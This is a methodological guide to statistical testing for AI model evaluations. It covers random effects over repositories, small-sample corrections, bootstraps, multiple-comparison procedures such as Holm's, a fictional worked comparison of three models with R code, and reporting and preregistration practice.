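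Several simulation studies have tested such models on medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Li and Redden (2015), in *Comparing denominator degrees of freedom approximations for the generalized linear mixed model*, simulated trials with 10 to 30 groups and pass/fail outcomes. The Kenward-Roger correction was too strict with fewer than 30 groups, especially when their sizes varied. Between-within degrees of freedom, here the number of groups minus 2, kept the error rate near 5% even with 10 groups.

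*Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* (Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues, 2022) used the same degrees of freedom with restricted pseudo-likelihood. When groups had about ten members each, the average error rate was 3.8% with 30 groups, 1.9% with 12 and 0.8% with 8. The Kenward-Roger correction was even stricter. With numerical integration instead of pseudo-likelihood, the error rate averaged 7% in trials with 8 or 12 very large groups and a fairly strong correlation within groups.

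These results apply to an AI evaluation that compares two sets of repositories, for example to test whether a model does better on Python projects than on Java projects. They do not apply when comparing models that all attempt the same tasks, because that comparison uses the within-group degrees of freedom. An evaluation with 12 repositories and hundreds of tasks would have hundreds of these, so the correction would have almost no effect.

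### Models whose strengths differ between repositories

A random intercept for each repository assumes that an easy repository is easier for every model by the same amount on the log-odds scale. If model A is better at web frameworks and model B at numerical code, this assumption is wrong, and the test produces too many false positives.

Hyun, Idu and colleagues (2024), in *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects*, measured the damage in a closely related problem. They simulated trials in 12 clinics, half of which used a new treatment, and tested whether the treatment effect differed between two subgroups of patients. Both subgroups were present in every clinic, just as every AI model attempts tasks from every repository. There was no true difference in the treatment effect, but the clinics' influence on the two subgroups was only partly correlated.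 With pass/fail outcomes and small-sample corrections, the false positive rates over 1,000 simulated trials were:

| Analysis | 100 patients per clinic | 25 to 300 patients per clinic |
|---|---|---|
| One random intercept per clinic | 13.8% | 21.0% |
| Separate random effects for the two subgroups | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| Separate effects, but one intercept if the fit was singular | 9.0% | 14.4% |
| Clustered standard errors with a small-sample correction | 7.2% | 8.7% |

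A fit is "singular" when the software estimates a variance as zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. Analysts often respond to a singular-fit warning by simplifying the statistical model. In the simulations with unequal clinics, this raised the false positive rate from 6.8% to 14.4%. The flexible model still had an acceptable error rate when the simpler model was true, so an analyst who expects AI models to have different strengths should specify the separate effects in advance and keep them.

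The choice of model can change whether a result is significant. Hyun and colleagues reanalysed a trial of addiction care in 12 clinics, which counted days of emergency and hospital care. They tested whether the treatment effect differed between men and women. The model with one intercept per clinic gave p = 0.01, and the model with separate effects gave p = 0.64.

Yu and colleagues' study of coding context used a logistic model with random intercepts for each project, each task and each pairing of a task with a language model. These intercepts don't allow the benefit of a context method to vary between projects. If the benefit does vary, the p-values for the methods are too small, although having 51 projects reduces the other small-sample problems.

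A missing random effect can also make a test too strict. McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, had eight language models answer the same yes/no questions about 200 papers and compared how often each model answered yes. Their logistic model had a random intercept for each paper but none for each question about a paper, so it left out most of the similarity between two models' answers to the same question. That similarity was high among the five strongest models, which agreed with one another at least 90% of the time. Leaving it out makes the standard errors too large. The researchers found no significant difference between their chosen baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other four strongest models, and used that to justify choosing the one they considered the smallest. The test also compared only how often the models answered yes, and two models can do so equally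 often while disagreeing about which papers deserve it.

### Parametric bootstrap

A parametric bootstrap replaces the standard reference distribution with a simulated one:

1. Fit the logistic model with all the μ's equal, and again with separate μ's.
2. Calculate the likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much better the second model fits.
3. Simulate a new table of passes and failures from the first model, using its estimated variances.
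4. Fit both models to the simulated table and calculate the statistic again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics that are at least as large as the real one.

This accounts for uncertainty in the variance estimates without a formula for the degrees of freedom. Hyun and colleagues used a related method that builds a confidence interval from 100 simulated datasets. With 12 clinics and pass/fail outcomes, the flexible model had an error rate of 4.1% when the simpler model was true. However, the simulated tables are only as realistic as the fitted model. If that model has one intercept per repository, the simulated AI models have the same relative strengths in every repository, so the bootstrap misses any real variation in those strengths.

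No method controls false positives in every design. Qiu, Cook and Bobb (2022), in *Evaluating tests for cluster-randomized trials with few clusters*, simulated trials with 10 or 20 groups. Likelihood ratio tests with between-within degrees of freedom usually worked well when the analysis adjusted for at most two other variables. When it adjusted for more and the trial had 10 groups of very unequal size, most tests gave too many false positives. The worst results came when the standard deviation of the group sizes was 1.5 times their mean. A benchmark with 12 repositories reaches this ratio if one repository supplies half the tasks and the others are equal in size. Qiu and colleagues advise statisticians to simulate their own design before choosing a test.

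### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model puts a prior on the spread between groups as well as on the average accuracy. This keeps the estimated spread from collapsing to zero, which is useful with few groups. Bowyer and colleagues give a simple version for a single model's accuracy θ. Each group t has its own accuracy

θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

and a small d means that groups differ widely. Two questions from the same group then have a correlation of 1/(1 + d). In their simulations, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave correct coverage in small samples, while this model did. As before, the simulations drew θ and d from the model's own priors.

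The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework (2025) applies hierarchical models of this kind to AI evaluations. The models can have levels for tasks, groups of tasks and AI models, but the analyst must specify which tasks belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, instead infer the groups from the text of the prompts. Their method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), groups prompts with similar embeddings and treats the number of groups as unknown. All prompts in a group share one success rate, and the overall score is the plain average of the group rates.

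They tested their method on four sets of attack prompts, running two small language models 25 times on each prompt. They estimate that treating all prompts as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The method also cut the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%.

The new method's intervals describe performance only on the groups of attacks in the benchmark, whereas the model of Bowyer and colleagues treats the groups as a sample from a larger population. On one set of attacks, the ordinary interval for the success rate was 22% to 40%, and the new method gave 24% to 28%. The new interval is narrower, even though the method assumes fewer independent samples, because it allows for chance in the runs but not in which groups the benchmark contains. With enough runs, its width would shrink to almost zero.

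Neither model guarantees a 5% false positive rate. A hierarchical model may give a 97% probability that A is better than B, but how often this happens when A and B are equally good depends on the priors. With seven repositories, the prior on the spread between them can determine the result. An analyst who needs a stated error rate should simulate comparisons of equally good AI models and count the false positives.

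### Clustered standard errors with few groups

With few groups, the clustered standard error is too small because the average difference is estimated from the same data, which pulls each group's total deviation towards zero. The cutoff of 1.96 raises the false positive rate further. For normal data and equal-sized groups, the false positive rate is 12.0% with 7 groups, 8.7% with 12, 7.1% with 20 and 5.8% with 50.

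Groups of unequal size make this much worse. Suppose one of 12 repositories supplies half the tasks, and the two models are equally good. A test that uses the clustered standard error and a cutoff of 1.96 gives a false positive in roughly 14% of evaluations if tasks from the same repository are unrelated. The rate is almost 30% if all the tasks in a repository favour the same model by the same amount.

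The bias-reduced estimator CR2 enlarges each group's residuals, which are too small because the group's own scores shift the fitted average toward them. In general, it multiplies the residuals by (I − H)^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix and H describes how strongly the group's own scores determine its fitted values. Thompson and colleagues tested an estimator of this form, named after its inventors, Kauermann and Carroll. With an independent working correlation, its standard errors were 2% too small on average in trials with 8 or 12 groups.

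For the average difference between two AI models, the matrix formula becomes simple. If group j has a share s_j of the n tasks and its deviations add up to T_j, then

SE² = (1/n²) Σⱼ Tⱼ² / (1 − sⱼ)

The squared total doubles for a repository with half the tasks and rises by about 5% for one with 5% of the tasks. When the groups are of equal size, the result is the ordinary standard error of the group averages.

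Satterthwaite's method provides the degrees of freedom for the cutoff. If tasks are independent with equal variances, they are given by

1/ν = Σⱼ sⱼ² + Σⱼ≠ₖ sⱼ²sₖ² / [(1 − sⱼ)(1 − sₖ)]

With twelve repositories of equal size, the test has 11 degrees of freedom and a cutoff of 2.20. If one repository supplies half the tasks, the degrees of freedom fall to 3.4 and the cutoff rises to 3.00. The false positive rate is then about 2% when tasks within a repository are unrelated and close to 5% when they all favour the same model. CR2 corrects the clustered standard error, and these degrees of freedom correct the cutoff. Kenward-Roger makes both corrections for linear mixed models.

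### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap avoids calculating degrees of freedom. To compare two models, the analyst divides the average difference by its clustered standard error to get a t statistic. The analyst then flips a coin for each repository and, if it lands tails, reverses the sign of every task difference in that repository. After each round of flips, the analyst recalculates the t statistic. The p-value is the share of these recalculated statistics at least as large as the original in absolute value.

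In this simple case, the wild bootstrap is a sign-flip test with repositories as the units. Its false positive rate is at most 5% if each repository's pattern of differences between A and B is as likely as the same pattern with A and B swapped. Repositories can differ in size, and tasks within them can be correlated in any way. The test needs at least six groups to reach significance at the 5% level. The smallest possible p-value is 2/128, or 0.016, with seven groups and 0.06 with five. In models with other predictors, the wild bootstrap flips the signs of the residuals from a model fitted under the null hypothesis, and the test is then only approximate.

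A t test on the group averages is simpler still. Thompson and colleagues found that this type of analysis, weighting every group equally, controlled the error rate most consistently. They ran 1,000 simulations per scenario and counted an error rate above 6.4% as inflated. Only 1% of scenarios exceeded that threshold. For pass/fail data, they first converted each group's result into log-odds, adding half a pass and half a failure so that groups with no passes or no failures had a finite value. An analyst comparing two AI models can do the same for each model, or use each repository's difference in pass rates.

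An analyst comparing several models over only a few repositories can apply the Huynh-Feldt correction to the table of repository averages. Each average may summarise dozens of pass/fail scores, so it matters little that a single attempt can only pass or fail.

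## A worked comparison of three models on eight tasks

The scores below are fictional. Three AI models, A, B and C, attempt the same eight long tasks. Each score is a model's average percentage over ten runs of a task, with partial credit. A and B are two versions of one system, and C comes from another developer.

| Task | A | B | C | A − B | A − C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
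| 2 | 40 | 41.5 | 42 | −1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 67 | 62.5 | 61 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 43 | 40.5 | 35 | 2.5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 66 | 65.5 | 70 | 0.5 | −4 | −4.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 55.5 | 48 | 4.5 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 59 | 56.5 | 57 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 45 | 40.5 | 37 | 4.5 | 8 | 3.5 |
| **Mean** | 55 | 52.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Sum of squared deviations from the mean** | 800 | 728 | 1,032 | 32 | 232 | 128 |

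The analyst wants to generalize to similar tasks, so the tasks are the units, with n = 8 tasks and m = 3 models.

### The omnibus tests

Hotelling's T² needs only two of the three columns of differences. For A − B and A − C, the sums of squares are 32 and 232. Multiplying the two deviations for each task and adding up the products gives 68. The determinant is 32 × 232 − 68² = 2,800, so

T² = 8 × 7 × (232 × 2.5² − 2 × 68 × 2.5 × 5 + 32 × 5²) / 2,800 = 11.0

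The large-sample Wald test compares T² = 11.0 with a chi-squared distribution on 2 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.004. The unadjusted F is T²/2 = 5.5, which gives p = 0.037 with n − 1 = 7 denominator degrees of freedom. The Kenward-Roger correction multiplies this F by λ = 6/7 and uses 6 denominator degrees of freedom, which gives F = 4.71 and p = 0.059. These values match Hotelling's exact test because the table is complete.

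Repeated measures ANOVA uses the same columns differently. The sum of squares between models is 8 × (2.5² + 0² + 2.5²) = 100. The residual sum of squares is (32 + 232 + 128)/3 = 130.7, on 14 degrees of freedom. This gives

F = (100/2) / (130.7/14) = 5.36

with p = 0.019 if sphericity holds. This F lies between the ordinary cutoff of 3.74 and the strictest possible one of 5.59, so the analyst has to estimate ε. The two uncorrelated contrasts have sample variances of 17.6 and 1.1, and Box's formula gives

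ε̂ = (17.6 + 1.1)² / [2 × (17.6² + 1.1²)] = 0.56

Huynh and Feldt's formula raises this to 0.59. The table compares all six results, with each test's false positive rate for normal data:

| Omnibus test | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared Wald test | 11.0 | 2 | 0.004 | 15.6% |
| Unstructured model, uncorrected | 5.50 | 2 and 7 | 0.037 | 7.7% |
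| Kenward-Roger (Hotelling) | 4.71 | 2 and 6 | 0.059 | 5% |
| Repeated measures ANOVA, uncorrected | 5.36 | 2 and 14 | 0.019 | 5% to 9%, depending on ε |
| Greenhouse-Geisser | 5.36 | 1.12 and 7.86 | 0.047 | Usually 5% or less |
| Huynh-Feldt | 5.36 | 1.19 and 8.32 | 0.044 | Close to 5% |

Ignoring which task each score came from would give a very different result. The residual sum of squares would be 800 + 728 + 1,032 = 2,560 on 21 degrees of freedom, giving F = 0.41 and p = 0.67. The large variation in difficulty between tasks would hide the differences between the models.

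### The three pairs

Each paired t test uses one column of differences. For A against B, the standard error is √(32/(7 × 8)) = 0.76, and t is 2.5/0.76 = 3.31.

| Pair | Difference | Standard error | t (7 degrees of freedom) | p | p after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 2.5 | 0.76 | 3.31 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| A − C | 5.0 | 2.04 | 2.46 | 0.044 | 0.087 |
| B − C | 2.5 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

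The strongest evidence is that A outperforms B, although A's lead over C is twice as large. The scores of A and B have a correlation of 0.98 across tasks, so the difference between them hardly changes. The difference between A and C varies more, with A leading by 12 points on task 6 and trailing by 4 on task 5. The standard error for A − C is therefore 2.7 times as large as for A − B, which more than outweighs A's larger lead over C.

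Pooling the variances would reverse this finding. A model with one random intercept per task gives every pair the same standard error of 1.53 points on 14 degrees of freedom. The p-value is then 0.006 for A against C and 0.12 for A against B, so the analyst would report a significant difference for the wrong pair.

### Holm's procedure

To keep the chance of any false positive among the three tests at 5% or less, the Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that only the smallest p-value needs such a strict threshold. With three tests, the steps are:

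1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/3 = 0.0167. Here 0.013 is smaller, so A and B differ.
2. Compare the next with 0.05/2 = 0.025. Here 0.044 is larger, so the procedure stops.
3. If step 2 had succeeded, compare the last with 0.05.

The analyst multiplies the p-values by 3, 2 and 1 to get the adjusted values in the table, which can be compared directly with 0.05. If a later adjusted value is lower than an earlier one, the analyst raises it to match.

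Suppose k of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first rejects one of them, none of the k has yet been rejected, so the threshold at that step is 0.05/k or stricter. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the k p-values to be at or below 0.05/k, and the chance of that is at most k × 0.05/k = 5%. This holds however the tests are correlated, which matters here because all three pairs share the same tasks.

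Holm's procedure rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more. In Holm's example of ten tests, four null hypotheses are true, four are false by six standard errors, and two are false by three. The probability of detecting both of the effects of three standard errors is 0.439 with Bonferroni's procedure and 0.565 with Holm's. Holm's procedure does not make confidence intervals narrower than Bonferroni's.

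With exactly three models, a procedure that Shaffer published in 1986 compares the second p-value with 0.05 instead of 0.025. If A and B have different means, C's mean cannot equal both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses is true. Under this procedure, the difference between A and C would be significant too, at 0.044.

### Why A beats B when the exact omnibus test finds nothing

T² is the squared t statistic of the most significant-looking weighting, which here is 23A − 24B + C. This is almost the same as A − B, whose own squared t is 10.9 instead of 11.0. The tests differ in how large that number must be:

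| Analysis | Squared t needed for A − B |
|---|---|
| A against B, chosen in advance | 5.6 |
| Smallest of three pairs, with Holm's correction | 9.8 |
| Any weighting of the three models (Hotelling) | 12.0 |

The omnibus test has the highest threshold because it also covers weightings that nobody would care about. Holm's procedure does not require a significant omnibus result, so an analyst who only wants to know which models differ can skip the omnibus test.

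### Choosing the test before seeing the scores

All the analyses in the next table are defensible for roughly normal data, and they support different claims:

| Plan | p | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Kenward-Roger omnibus test | 0.059 | None |
| Huynh-Feldt omnibus test | 0.044 | The three means are not all equal |
| A against B only | 0.013 | A scores higher than B |
| A against C only | 0.044 | A scores higher than C |
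| Three pairs, Holm | 0.039, 0.087, 0.14 | A scores higher than B |
| Three pairs, Shaffer | 0.039, 0.044, 0.14 | A scores higher than B and C |

Running every analysis in the table and then choosing the most welcome result raises the false positive rate above 5%. The right analysis depends on the question the analyst set out to answer, so it cannot be determined from the data.

Researchers should therefore write the plan before the runs start. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) asks them to specify the exact statistical tests, how they will interpret the results, and a rule for models that fail validity checks. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says the plan should also define the family of tests that share one error rate. In this example, the plan would state whether the family includes one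 pair of models or all three pairs.

A dated file is enough for most purposes, but stronger guarantees take little extra work. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) put its predictions, pass criteria, prompts and judging scripts in one file and recorded that file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes with any edit. An automatic check recalculated the hash at every change to the project. If the researchers found a flaw after running experiments, they left the original file in place.

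The best analysis of these three models depends on what someone wants to know. The developer of A and B probably wants to know whether the new version improves on the old one, and needs only the first paired t test. A buyer choosing among all three needs to compare every pair, using Holm's or Shaffer's procedure. Someone who wants to know whether the choice of model matters at all needs an omnibus test, which with eight tasks and three models would usually be the Huynh-Feldt test.

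### R code for each test

The first block enters the scores and runs the tests that need no extra packages:

```r
A <- c(60, 40, 67, 43, 66, 60, 59, 45)
B <- c(57.5, 41.5, 62.5, 40.5, 65.5, 55.5, 56.5, 40.5)
C <- c(50, 42, 61, 35, 70, 48, 57, 37)
wide <- cbind(A, B, C)

# Hotelling: F = 4.71 on 2 and 6, p = 0.059
fit  <- lm(wide ~ 1)
fit0 <- update(fit, ~ 0)
anova(fit, fit0, X = ~ 1)

# Repeated measures ANOVA, with both corrections
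anova(fit, fit0, X = ~ 1, test = "Spherical")

# Paired t tests with Holm's correction
p <- c(AB = t.test(A, B, paired = TRUE)$p.value,
       AC = t.test(A, C, paired = TRUE)$p.value,
       BC = t.test(B, C, paired = TRUE)$p.value)
p.adjust(p, method = "holm")

# Bonferroni interval for one of three pairs
t.test(A, B, paired = TRUE, conf.level = 1 - 0.05/3)
```

The `X = ~ 1` argument removes each task's overall level, so the test covers only differences between models. Without it, the null hypothesis would be that all three means are zero. R Documentation's *Comparisons between Multivariate Linear Models* warns that R's Huynh-Feldt ε can differ from the one in SAS 8.2, but the two agree for a single group of tasks, as here.

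The mixed models require the mmrm package and one row per score:

```r
library(mmrm)
library(car)
long <- data.frame(
  score = c(wide),
  model = factor(rep(c("A", "B", "C"), each = 8)),
  task  = factor(rep(1:8, times = 3)))
L <- rbind(c(0, 1, 0), c(0, 0, 1))

# Kenward-Roger: F = 4.71 on 2 and 6, p = 0.059
kr <- mmrm(score ~ model + us(model | task), data = long,
           method = "Kenward-Roger",
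           vcov = "Kenward-Roger-Linear")
df_md(kr, L)

# Default settings: F = 5.50 on 2 and 7, p = 0.037
sat <- mmrm(score ~ model + us(model | task), data = long)
df_md(sat, L)

# Chi-squared Wald test: 11.0 on 2, p = 0.004
Anova(sat, type = "II", test.statistic = "Chisq")
```

The rows of `L` define the differences B − A and C − A. The package accepts only one score per task and model, according to its introduction on CRAN, so the analyst must average the ten runs first.

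The mmrm package's "Between-Within" option does not reproduce SAS's default for an unstructured model (see the package's guide, *between within*). Here it would use 14 degrees of freedom instead of 7 and give p = 0.017.

### What the analyst may claim

If the plan was to test all three pairs with Holm's correction, the analyst can claim that A scores higher than B on tasks like these eight, but not that it scores higher than C. It would also be wrong to write that A is better than B but no better than C. C has the lowest average, and the data are compatible with anything from a small lead for C over A to an 11-point lead for A. The comparison of A with C is less precise than the comparison of A with B. If the differences between A and C varied as much in a new sample as they do here, a single planned test would need about 13 tasks to detect a true 5-point lead for A with 80% power.

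The claim about A and B also relies on the differences being roughly normal, which eight tasks are too few to confirm. A sign-flip test doesn't need that assumption. Only 6 of the 256 sign patterns give an average difference at least as far from zero as 2.5, so the p-value for A against B is 0.023. It is 0.063 for A against C and 0.16 for B against C. Holm's correction raises the p-value for A against B to 0.070. The finding is therefore fragile, and a careful paper would report the sign-flip result as a secondary check, not as a replacement for the planned test.

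The intervals need care too. Miller's 1.96 standard errors would give 1.0 to 9.0 points for A's lead over C, whereas the correct t interval is 0.2 to 9.8. Neither allows for testing three pairs. Bonferroni intervals do, and they run from −1.4 to 11.4 for A − C, which agrees with the Holm result. A paper could say:

> Before running the models, we planned to compare each pair of models with a paired t test over tasks, using Holm's correction. Over eight tasks with ten runs each, A scored 2.5 points higher than B (Bonferroni-adjusted 95% interval 0.1 to 4.9, t(7) = 3.31, adjusted p = 0.039). We did not find significant differences between A and C (5.0 points, −1.4 to 11.4, adjusted p = 0.087) or between B and C (2.5 points, −2.2 to 7.2, adjusted p = 0.14).

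### What to report

Official guidance covers parts of this. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to consider whether there are enough test items, but leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* argues that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. For a small comparison of several models, a reader needs:

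- **The claim and the unit.** Say whether the result concerns these tasks, tasks like them or a training method, and how the tasks were selected.
- **The size of the table.** Give n, m, the number of runs per score and the number of independent groups, such as repositories.
- **Missing scores.** Explain which runs failed, why, and what the analysis did about them.
- **The exact test.** Name the covariance structure, the degrees-of-freedom method and the software version. "We fitted a mixed model" could describe p-values from 0.004 to 0.059 here.
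- **The full result.** Give the statistic, both degrees of freedom and the p-value, so that readers can check whether the software applied the correction.
- **The size of each difference.** Include standard errors and intervals, and say whether the intervals allow for multiple comparisons.
- **The family of tests.** List every comparison, including those that were not significant, and name the correction.
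- **The timing of decisions.** State what the plan fixed before the runs and label everything else exploratory. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also asks for the history of pilot tests, since discarded prompts and settings are further chances to find a difference.
- **The score table.** Publish every unit's score for every model. Here that takes 24 numbers, from which a reader can recalculate every test.

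## Judging published claims that one AI model beats another

Judging a claim that one AI model beats another starts with finding out how the researchers tested it. AI researchers seem to use unstructured covariance models rarely, so the inflated error rates those models can cause probably don't affect most published comparisons. Other errors can affect these comparisons, and several cause more false positives than a small sample does.

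### Which tests AI papers use

Many papers report no statistical test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six major conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Significance testing is more common in some other parts of machine learning. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 studies of a method that creates artificial examples of rare classes, and 73% used a significance test. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found tests based on p-values in 46 of 101 studies.

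Recent AI papers that do test use a wide range of methods:

- **Bootstrap over test cases.** *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), on automatic metrics for radiology reports, resampled the test cases 10,000 times to get intervals, and applied Holm's correction to its paired tests.
- **t tests over users or training runs.** *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2026), on recommender systems, averaged three training seeds for each user and then ran paired t tests over the users. Liu and colleagues ran t tests over three training runs.
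- **Mixed models with random intercepts.** *AMEL* (2026) asked whether earlier messages in a conversation bias the judgments of 12 language models. Its mixed model has a random intercept for each language model, and its z statistics rely on the normal cutoff. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) used a random intercept for each narrative, with Satterthwaite's method.
- **Logistic mixed models.** Yu and colleagues tested 18 comparisons that they had specified in advance, with Holm's correction. McGinness and colleagues used Dunnett's test, which adjusts for comparing several models with one baseline.

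None of these papers fits an unstructured covariance. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), which studies moral judgments by groups of language models, comes closest. One of its candidate statistical models lets both the average answer and the effect of repetition vary between moral dilemmas. If repetition is treated as a numeric variable, that takes only three variance and covariance parameters.

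The reviews counted tests rather than covariance structures, so their figures do not show exactly how rare the unstructured model is. Software may be part of the reason it is rare, since R's popular `lmer` function does not by default fit this model to a table with one score per cell. Clinical researchers use it more readily. For example, *Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects* (2026) fitted both it and compound symmetry to three measurements per participant.

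### What a random intercept assumes

A statistical model with one random intercept per task avoids the inflated false-positive rate of an unstructured model. But it assumes compound symmetry, so it gives the difference between every pair of AI models the same standard error. The main risk is that some differences vary more across tasks than others, which would make the shared standard error too small for some pairs and too large for others.

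When Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on MMLU-Pro, the mixed model gave every pair a standard error of 1.30 percentage points. Paired tests gave 1.13 points for Yi-6B and Yi-6B-Chat, two versions of one system, and 1.40 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1. If the paired figures are right, a nominal 5% test using the shared standard error has a false positive rate of 2.4% for the first pair and 6.9% for the second.

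That distortion is small, partly because each model answered each question only once. The distortion can be much larger after averaging repeated runs, as in the fictional comparison on eight tasks, where the paired standard errors ranged from 0.76 to 2.04 points. Paired t tests avoid the assumption of equal variances, which the Kenward-Roger correction keeps.

A random intercept can also leave out variation that matters for the claim. In *AMEL*, the intercept lets some language models be more negative than others, but the analysis assumes that earlier messages shift all 12 by the same amount. If the shift varies between language models, the z statistics are too large for a claim about language models in general, for which the sample size is 12. The main effect had a z of 14.3, so it would remain significant after a moderate correction. *AMEL* also reports a check with standard errors clustered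 by language model, and does not extend the result to model families outside the study.

### A mixed model for leaderboards

Mandujano Reyes proposes a mixed model as a general method for comparing several AI models on the same questions. The score of a model on a question is the sum of an overall average, an effect for the model, a random effect for the question's group, a random effect for the question itself, and noise. In R, the formula is

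`score ~ model + (1 | cluster) + (1 | cluster:question)`

and the lmerTest package tests it with Satterthwaite or Kenward-Roger degrees of freedom.

The formula needs random effects for both subject and question. Mandujano Reyes first included only the 14 subjects, and the standard error for comparing a pair of models was 1.57 points, close to what an unpaired test would give. Adding the questions reduced it to 1.30 and raised the omnibus F from 3.07 to 4.45. Difficulty varies far more between questions within a subject (estimated variance 0.057) than between subjects (0.011), so most of the benefit of pairing comes from the question term. Readers can check for this mistake by comparing a paper's standard errors with those from an unpaired test. If they are nearly equal even though the models tend to fail on the same questions, the analysis probably left out the pairing.

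In the simulation of four equally good models on 400 questions, 19.2% of evaluations had at least one false positive without a correction. Bonferroni's correction cut this to 4.2%, close to the omnibus ANOVA's 5.2%. The uncorrected rate would have been 26.5% if the six pairwise tests were independent. It was lower because the pairs share models, so a model that scores well by chance tends to cause several false positives in the same evaluation.

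The real comparison covered six open models of about 7 billion parameters, with accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly in uncorrected paired tests, and three still did after Bonferroni's or Holm's correction. The other two pairs differed by 3.7 and 3.3 percentage points, with uncorrected p-values of 0.009 and 0.010.

One of the three surviving results depends on which correction is used. Mistral-7B-v0.1 led Yi-6B by 3.8 points, and the mixed model gave p = 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes counts this as a near miss. Holm's procedure would have kept the result, because its p-value is the third smallest and the threshold at that rank is 0.05/13, or 0.0038. A researcher who had not chosen between the two corrections in advance could have reported either outcome.

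The small-sample correction made no difference here. By default, the software skips both the Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger corrections for pairwise comparisons when a dataset has more than 3,000 scores, so it used the normal cutoff of 1.96. The t cutoff with 7,480 degrees of freedom rounds to the same value. With four models and 400 questions, even an uncorrected omnibus test with an unstructured covariance would have a false positive rate of 5.1%. At this sample size, correcting for multiple comparisons lowers the false positive rate by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 for a small-sample correction.

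The proposed statistical model has a small-sample problem if the claim extends beyond the 14 subjects, because its random effect for each subject shifts all six AI models equally. If some AI models are better at law and others at physics, a claim about new subjects also needs a random effect for each AI model within each subject. In a balanced design, the omnibus test would then have 65 denominator degrees of freedom instead of 7,480. The cutoff for significance would rise only from 2.2 to 2.4, but the standard errors could grow much more.

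### Comparisons over a few training seeds

Reinforcement learning researchers drew attention to the problem of using few seeds. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings and different seeds. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Colas and colleagues then measured how often common tests report a difference between identical algorithms, and warned against bootstrap tests with few seeds. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) recommended reporting interval estimates instead of bare averages, and released a library, rliable, for doing so. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, points out that rliable is meant for large benchmarks, not small custom test sets.

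A 95% bootstrap interval is too narrow with three seeds. Resampling three runs has 27 equally likely outcomes, and one of them repeats the lowest run three times. That outcome has a probability of 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end. The same is true for the highest run, so the interval runs from the lowest run to the highest. It misses the true average whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens 25% of the time if the distribution is symmetric. This error rate is higher than the 18.9% from using a cutoff of 1.96 with three pairs.

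Using more seeds makes intervals more reliable, but the improvement is slow. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), a paper on cross-validation in benchmarking, resampled seeds to compute nominal 95% intervals. In its simulations, these intervals contained the true value 90.0% of the time with 50 seeds and 93.3% with 200.

Resampling a small set of test items has the same weakness. Arawjo simulated many types of evaluation with fewer than 100 items, and bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all of them. For paired pass/fail scores, none of the bootstrap methods reached its stated coverage even with 100 items. Arawjo instead recommends Bonett and Price's interval, which had better worst-case coverage in these simulations than the Bayesian paired method of Bowyer and colleagues. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

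Some current papers handle small numbers of seeds well. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%. For models they trained with three seeds, they show the full range of results and state that it is not a confidence interval. This warning is useful because, when two equally good methods are run with three seeds each, their ranges fail to overlap in 10% of comparisons.

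Zhao and colleagues also used the right unit of analysis, the seed, in an experiment with 72 small training runs. Two language models had to predict which of two runs would end with the lower loss, given a description of a code change that had not yet taken effect. Both models were right on all 36 pairs, while picking the run that was ahead at the time was right on 46%. The 36 pairs came from only six seeds, so the researchers counted the seeds in which each model beat this simple rule. Each model did so in all six, which gives p = 0.031, the smallest value possible with six seeds. Treating the 36 pairs as independent would have given a far smaller p-value.

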